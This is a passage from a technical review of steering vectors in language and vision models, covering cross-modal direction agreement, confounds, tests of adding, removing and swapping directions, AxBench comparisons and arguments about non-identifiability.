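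Among the 46 networks, those whose directions agreed more within each kind of picture also tended to have directions that agreed more across kinds, for all ten changes. In those networks, a direction from one kind of picture was also better at classifying another kind. It therefore seems more plausible in some networks than in others that the direction for number represents a feature. In the network trained on labels, "three rather than two" seems to be a different direction for each kind of picture.

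### Text and images

Directions for the same concept can also be compared between text and images. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* uses three models, each of which generates both text and images with the same weights. It uses the sentence pairs described earlier and adds image pairs. An editing model made each image pair by changing one picture in two opposite ways, for example by making the same person happier and sadder. The study takes the text activation at the last token and averages the image activation over all the image tokens.

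In the middle layers of UniAR, the model with the clearest results, the text and image directions had cosines between 0.14 and 0.60 for five of the eight concepts, compared with about ±0.03 for random directions. The cosine was 0.47 for happy versus sad, but close to zero for size, distance and left versus right. In Liquid, the second model, cosines reached 0.51, but in the third, Emu3.5, only colour was clearly above zero, at no more than 0.24.

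The image and text directions agreed even though the image and text activations were far apart. In UniAR, the mean activation for happy images was more than ten times as far from the mean for happy sentences as from the mean for sad images. Whatever distinguishes all images from all text cancels in the subtraction, like the constant b in the additive model, so the two differences can be similar.

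Vectors from one medium also steered the other. In the middle layers of UniAR, text vectors had 84% as much effect on images as image vectors did, and image vectors had 74% as much effect on text as text vectors did. A higher cosine between the text and image vectors went only loosely with better transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.38 over 63 combinations of model, concept and layers. The text and image directions for distance, for example, were almost at right angles in UniAR, but averaged over the three models, the transferred vectors had more than 80% of the usual effect both ways.

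One reason may be that the study chose a separate range of strengths for each setting, and the transferred vectors generally needed larger ones. Suppose an image vector has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction that matters for text. Adding it at ten times the strength of a perfectly aligned vector of equal length moves the text activations just as far along that direction, though it also moves them far in other directions. A low cosine alone therefore doesn't show that two vectors have different effects.

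### Agreement on a confound

Agreement between pairs shows that the contrast has a repeatable part, and agreement across kinds of input shows that this part does not depend on the kind. Neither shows that the part is the concept rather than a confound. Suppose every difference is v + k + r, where v is the concept, k is a confound present in all the pairs, and r is noise. The sign-flip test flips v and k together, so the p-value is just as low for a confound as for a concept. Comparing two halves of the data, or leaving out one pair at a time, has the same weakness.

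Agreement between two kinds of input is evidence against a confound only if the confound changes between them. Agreement between sentences and pictures makes it unlikely that the shared part comes from word length or from marks left by the editing model, because each of these affects only one medium. It doesn't rule out properties that accompany the concept in both. Happy sentences and happy faces are both pleasant, so a direction for pleasantness would agree across the two just as well as one for happiness would. Three dots or three spheres usually cover more of a picture than two, so those directions may agree because of the covered area. Agreement between dots and handwritten digits is harder to explain by covered area, and in SigLIP it was much weaker, with a corrected cosine of about 0.26.

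A researcher who suspects a confound can reverse it in half the pairs. If the positive reviews are longer than the negative ones in one half and shorter in the other, the two halves give v + k and v − k. When v and k are at right angles and k is twice as long as v, the cosine between these two directions is −0.6, similar to that between the directions from affirmative and negated statements in the early layers of Llama. Each half would pass the test with flipped signs by itself, so the researcher would have to compare the two halves to see the effect of length.

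## What adding or removing the direction can show

Even when pairs of inputs give a consistent direction, it may be unclear what the network does with it. Researchers can test this more directly by changing the activations while leaving the text alone. Saying that a model has a "hostility direction" could mean any of four things, each of which needs its own test: that the direction predicts whether a review is hostile, that adding it makes the model complain, that removing it stops the model from complaining, or that the network normally uses it to produce complaints.

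### Four claims and four tests

Suppose an activation has four entries, and later layers compute the strength of a complaint as

y = x₃ · (x₂ + x₄).

Friendly reviews have the activation (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives y = 0. Hostile reviews have (1, 0, 1, 1), which gives y = 1. Each entry behaves differently in the tests:

| Entry | Predicts hostility | Adding 1 to it makes a friendly review produce a complaint | Setting it to 0 stops the complaint on a hostile review | Network normally uses it to tell the reviews apart |
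|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Yes | No | No | No |
| x₂ | No | Yes | No | No |
| x₃ | No | No | Yes | No |
| x₄ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Later layers don't use x₁. They would respond to x₂, but no real review activates it. They depend on x₃, but its value is the same for every review.

Testing prediction requires new inputs in which the likely confounds are balanced. Testing addition requires comparing the steered model with the unsteered one and with a model steered by random vectors that disturb it equally. The researcher also has to check that the behaviour appears only where it should, since the vector that fixed Llama's missed contradictions also made it answer "contradiction" to compatible statements. An average effect isn't enough, because Braun found datasets in which a vector moved the model the wrong way on up to half the questions.

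To test removal, she can replace the component along the direction with its average value:

a′ = a − [u · (a − m)]u,

where u is the direction rescaled to length 1 and m is the mean activation over all the inputs. Using the average instead of zero leaves x₃ alone, since it never varies. She should also remove random directions for comparison, and check that the model can still do unrelated tasks.

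A confound can make removal misleading in two ways. In the earlier example with one unit of concept and three of topic, the difference of means was (1, 3). Removing the component along it makes the two means equal, but only changes the concept's own direction from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.3). Later layers that use only the first entry still receive 90% of the concept, so a behaviour that depends entirely on the concept may survive. The topic's direction changes from (0, 1) to (−0.3, 0.1), so a behaviour that depends on the topic would nearly disappear.

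To test whether the network normally uses a component, the researcher can swap its value between two real inputs. In the example, swapping x₄ between a friendly and a hostile review exchanges their complaint strengths, while swapping any other entry changes nothing. But this test can fail when the direction is a mixture. Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0, 0) gives both reviews a complaint strength of 0.5, although the network normally uses neither x₁ nor x₂ to tell them apart. The component differs between the reviews because of x₁, and changing it also changes x₂, which affects the output. The researcher therefore has to test the parts of a vector separately as well as the whole vector.

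### Detection and steering in AxBench

The largest comparison of prediction and addition is the benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which uses 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features and tests two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it. All the concepts shared the same 72 negative examples, which were Gemma's own responses to unrelated instructions.

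For detection, each method had to rank new texts containing the concept above texts without it. Some of the negative test texts used a related word in another sense. For steering, Gemma wrote responses of up to 128 tokens to ten instructions per concept. A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the whole score zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best on five instructions and reported the scores on the other five. The averages over the four layers were:

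| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier using word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature that supplied the concept's name | 0.695 | 0.165 |

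The top three methods did not differ significantly at detection. At steering, the difference of means scored more than twice as high as the linear classifier but far below prompting. Prompting had the highest average of all the methods, which included several kinds of fine-tuning.

The detection scores don't show that the difference of means isolated the concepts. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so every vector includes the difference between the two models' writing. The harder negatives partly control for this, because GPT-4o mini wrote them too. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, which means much of the difference was visible in the vocabulary.

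The steering scores can help someone choose a method, but they are weak evidence about how the network represents a concept. A prompt can change many variables at many layers and tokens, so a single vector added at one layer could score lower than prompting even if it matched a variable the network uses.

### Steering with the same side effects

AxBench chose a separate strength for each method and concept, so the vectors may have disturbed the model by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They measured how much each vector changed the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences, then compared the vectors' effects at strengths that made this change equal.

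They tested a series of directions between a classifier's weights and the difference of means:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹d, rescaled to length 1.

Here Σ is the covariance within the two sets and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, w is corrected for the covariance, as it would be in a classifier. As λ grows, w turns towards d.

For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for detection were near the classifier end in all three models, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. This fits Belrose's argument for steering with the difference of means.

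For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but they had computed the directions from reviews that were longer than the prompts they used for steering. When they used the same texts to compute the directions and to test steering, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best directions for steering were still closer to the difference of means than the best directions for detection were. They measured changes in the scores of answers and words, so a larger effect doesn't necessarily mean that the model gave a different answer.

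*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar result from a 70-billion-parameter model. Steering with the mean difference suppressed the model's use of tools far more than steering with a classifier's direction did. But at steps where the model used tools, the cosines between its activations and the mean difference varied widely and often formed two clusters. The mean difference could therefore control tool use without clearly indicating when the model was using tools.

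Another experiment by Sadeghi and Becker shows why steering needs to be compared with random vectors. They steered the three models towards "unknown" on factual questions from the PopQA dataset. On questions that a model got wrong with inconsistent answers, this raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random vectors with the same side effects raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. On questions that a model sometimes got right, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the wrong answers, and random vectors corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These corrections don't show that the vector helped the models recall facts, because there were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, too few to show a difference from random vectors.

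### Why a successful push does not identify one vector

Even an effect much larger than that of random vectors doesn't establish which vector the network uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a general argument for this:

1. For a small push, the change in the output scores is approximately c·Jv, where v is the vector, c its strength and J the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each output score changes with each entry of the activation.
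2. Suppose later layers ignore some vector n, so that Jn = 0.
3. Then J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv, so v and v + n change the output equally.
4. The same is true of v plus any multiple of n, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

In the example with four entries, the Jacobian of y, the complaint output, is (0, 1, 0, 1) for a friendly review. Adding the difference of means, (1, 0, 0, 1), therefore raises y by exactly 1. So does adding (0, 0, 0, 1), which is the entry the network normally uses, or (1, 1, 0, 0), which consists of two entries it doesn't normally use, even though these two vectors are at right angles.

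The argument depends on some vectors having no effect on the output for any input. J has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each entry of the activation, so it usually has far more rows than columns, and there may be no non-zero vector that it sends exactly to zero. J also changes with the input, so a vector that has little effect on one prompt may matter on another. For example, a small change to x₃ has no effect on the output for a friendly review but affects the complaint for a hostile one.

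To estimate how many directions the models ignore, the paper measured how much their activations varied over 200 prompts, and found almost no variation in most directions. But 200 activations can vary around their mean in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have shown no variation whatever the later layers did. Later layers can also use a direction that varies little. In the example, x₂ never varies, but changing it changes the output. The paper acknowledges that it has not shown that the directions with little variation are the same as the ones the models ignore.

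### Testing equivalent vectors

The paper also tested the argument by steering Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, it computed a difference of means v from 50 pairs, then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v. Automatic classifiers scored the trait in the models' responses to 100 new prompts. The paper compared steering with and without the random vector using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and treated a d below 0.2 as meaning the two were equivalent. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen.

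Chance alone would produce differences about this small, since two independent sets of 100 responses would differ by about 0.11 on average even if the random vector did nothing. But a vector of length 1 may be too small to test the argument. If v has length 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 gives a sum whose cosine with v is still 0.98. Sadeghi and Becker found that activations near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B have a length of about 10, so the random vector was about a tenth as long as the activation.

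A second experiment measured how far random vectors of the same length as v moved the model's output scores. If these vectors had little effect on later layers, the scores should barely have moved. Adding a random vector to v moved the scores 54% to 84% as far as v itself had in Llama, and 85% to 105% as far in Qwen. The random vectors therefore affected the output, even if the trait classifiers did not detect it.

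The paper instead emphasises a comparison between adding a random vector and replacing v with an unrelated random vector r. Adding a random vector moved the scores only 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as the replacement did in Qwen, and 0.47 to 0.68 times as far in Llama. But replacing v with r means adding r − v, which has length √2 when v and r have length 1 and are at right angles. If later layers responded equally in all directions, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's ratios are close to this value, which is expected from length alone. Llama's are all lower, so its later layers may respond less to random directions than to v.

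For sentiment in Llama, the difference of means and the first principal component of the activations had a cosine of −0.54, but steering with them gave similar sentiment scores, with a Cohen's d of 0.19. The negative sign is not meaningful by itself, because a principal component can point either way along its line. However, the steering used the component in that orientation, so the similar effects are surprising.

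Suppose the two vectors have the same length and their effects add. The principal component is then −0.54 times the difference of means plus 0.84 times a perpendicular vector. If the difference of means has effect E, the perpendicular vector must have an effect of (1 + 0.54)/0.84 × E, or about 1.8E, for the principal component to have effect E too. That is possible, but the difference of means and the principal component would also have similar scores if neither changed the sentiment much.

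To rule that out, we need to know how much each vector changed the scores compared with no steering. The paper includes unsteered scores only as the starting points of a graph, and its values of Cohen's d compare steered responses with one another. If v raised a trait by 0.3 standard deviations, a change of 0.2 would be two-thirds of that effect, which is not negligible.

In another test, steering with and without the added vector gave scores that differed by a Cohen's d of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to the high variance of the classifier scores, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance should make d smaller for the same difference in means. A better experiment would report four conditions for each trait: no steering, v alone, the added vector alone, and both, with the two vectors equally long. If v had a large effect,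 the added vector alone had none, and adding it to v barely changed the output scores, that would be good evidence for equivalence.

### Which part of the vector does the work

These problems with the tests don't refute the argument, but its conclusion is easy to misread. The contrast set, layer and token position determine the difference of means exactly, but the effect on behaviour doesn't show which part of that vector later layers respond to.

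In the example, the difference of means is (1, 0, 0, 1), but only its last entry affects the complaint. Something similar may happen in Gemma 3 12B. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's effect by assuming that only its component along the difference of means mattered. For truthfulness, they predicted that one intermediate direction would have 53% of the effect of the difference of means, but it had 107%. They attribute this to a large component of Gemma's difference of means that neither predicts the concept nor steers the model. In another Gemma model, Nguyen and colleagues found that one coordinate made up most of a negation vector, but removing it hardly changed the effect.

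Another part of the vector may work against the intended behaviour. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) looks for the directions along which the behavioural loss curves most sharply as the steering vector changes. These typically contain only 1% to 5% of the mean difference's squared length. Using only that part to steer reversed the behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, and removing it from the vector made steering more robust. A vector that has the intended effect on average can therefore contain components with opposite effects, as the unsafe vector of Hiramatsu and colleagues did.

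### The same target, different side effects

When vectors change one behaviour equally well, measuring their effects on other behaviours can help distinguish them. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) computes vectors for 20 human values, such as achievement and tolerance. Schwartz's theory of values places these around a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The paper compares methods based on contrasts between activations with methods that choose a vector by optimising the model's answers.

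In the base version of Qwen 3.5 9B, steering with the difference of means made the model choose the intended answer 11.7 percentage points more often, compared with 9.6 for an optimised vector called OPT. But the cosines between the difference-of-means vectors for different values had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the theory's predictions, while those between the OPT vectors had a correlation of only 0.11, which was not statistically significant. The two sets of vectors therefore had similar effects on their targets, but the relationships between vectors were quite different in each set.

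The result for Llama 3.1 8B was less clear. The difference of means gained 17.6 points and OPT only 6.0, so the difference in geometry could partly reflect how well each method steered the model.

Before computing the cosines, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of the 20 vectors, which removes anything they all share. One thing they may share is the difference between human and machine writing, because people wrote most of the value-aligned answers and a language model wrote most of the neutral ones. Another confound remains because one argument can express several values. If tolerance and concern for others often appear in the same arguments, their difference-of-means vectors will be similar even if the network represents them separately. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on texts that mostly had a single value label. The correlations fell, but the contrast-based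 methods still matched the theory better.

They also steered towards each value and tested the effect on the others. Contrast-based vectors tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken conflicting ones, while the optimised vectors had less predictable side effects. So vectors that seem equivalent on one behaviour may differ on others, and testing more behaviours narrows down which ones are equivalent overall. But predictable side effects don't establish that each vector is a single feature, because a vector that mixes several values would also strengthen compatible ones.

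### How soon the network responds

Researchers have also tried to recognise features without choosing a target behaviour. They changed activations by increasing amounts in different directions and measured how far the activations at the second-to-last layer moved. If a network suppresses small, irrelevant disturbances but responds to its own features, a large response should require a smaller change along a feature direction than along a random one.

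Preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B used differences of means between English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female texts, each computed from 30 matched prompts per side. The experiments rotated the last-token activations of new prompts from one side towards the other, keeping their length constant. For comparison, they also rotated activations along SAE directions and along differences between randomly chosen web texts.

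The models responded to much smaller rotations towards the difference-of-means directions than towards random or SAE directions. The results were similar when the researchers added the vectors without fixing the activation's length, measured changes in next-token probabilities, or made the change at a later layer. In Qwen, rotating English activations about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made about 80% of the output tokens Mandarin.

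This is evidence that later layers are unusually sensitive to difference-of-means directions, as the feature reading predicts. But the mixture reading can also explain it, because English and Mandarin texts differ in vocabulary, grammar and the likely next token, and changing all of these together could produce a strong response. The relational reading can explain it too, because the test prompts came from the same two conditions as the contrast, and the vector moves an English activation towards where Mandarin activations normally lie. A random difference between two other texts has no such relation to the prompt.

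The weak response to SAE directions is also ambiguous. If each of the network's features had its own threshold, a change along one feature's direction should cross that threshold at a shorter length than a change along a mixture of features, because the mixture changes each feature by only part of its length. The weak response could therefore mean that the SAEs found the wrong directions, or that later layers respond to several changes together.

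Researchers could next split a difference of means into parts, rescale each part to the same length, and compare the network's responses to the parts with its response to the whole vector. An early response to one part alone would favour the feature reading, particularly if swapping that part between real inputs also changed the behaviour. If several parts had separate effects that recurred in other contrasts, that would favour a mixture. Researchers could also compute a vector from two sets that differ only in topic. If the network responded to that vector just as early, an early response would not help distinguish a concept from a confound.
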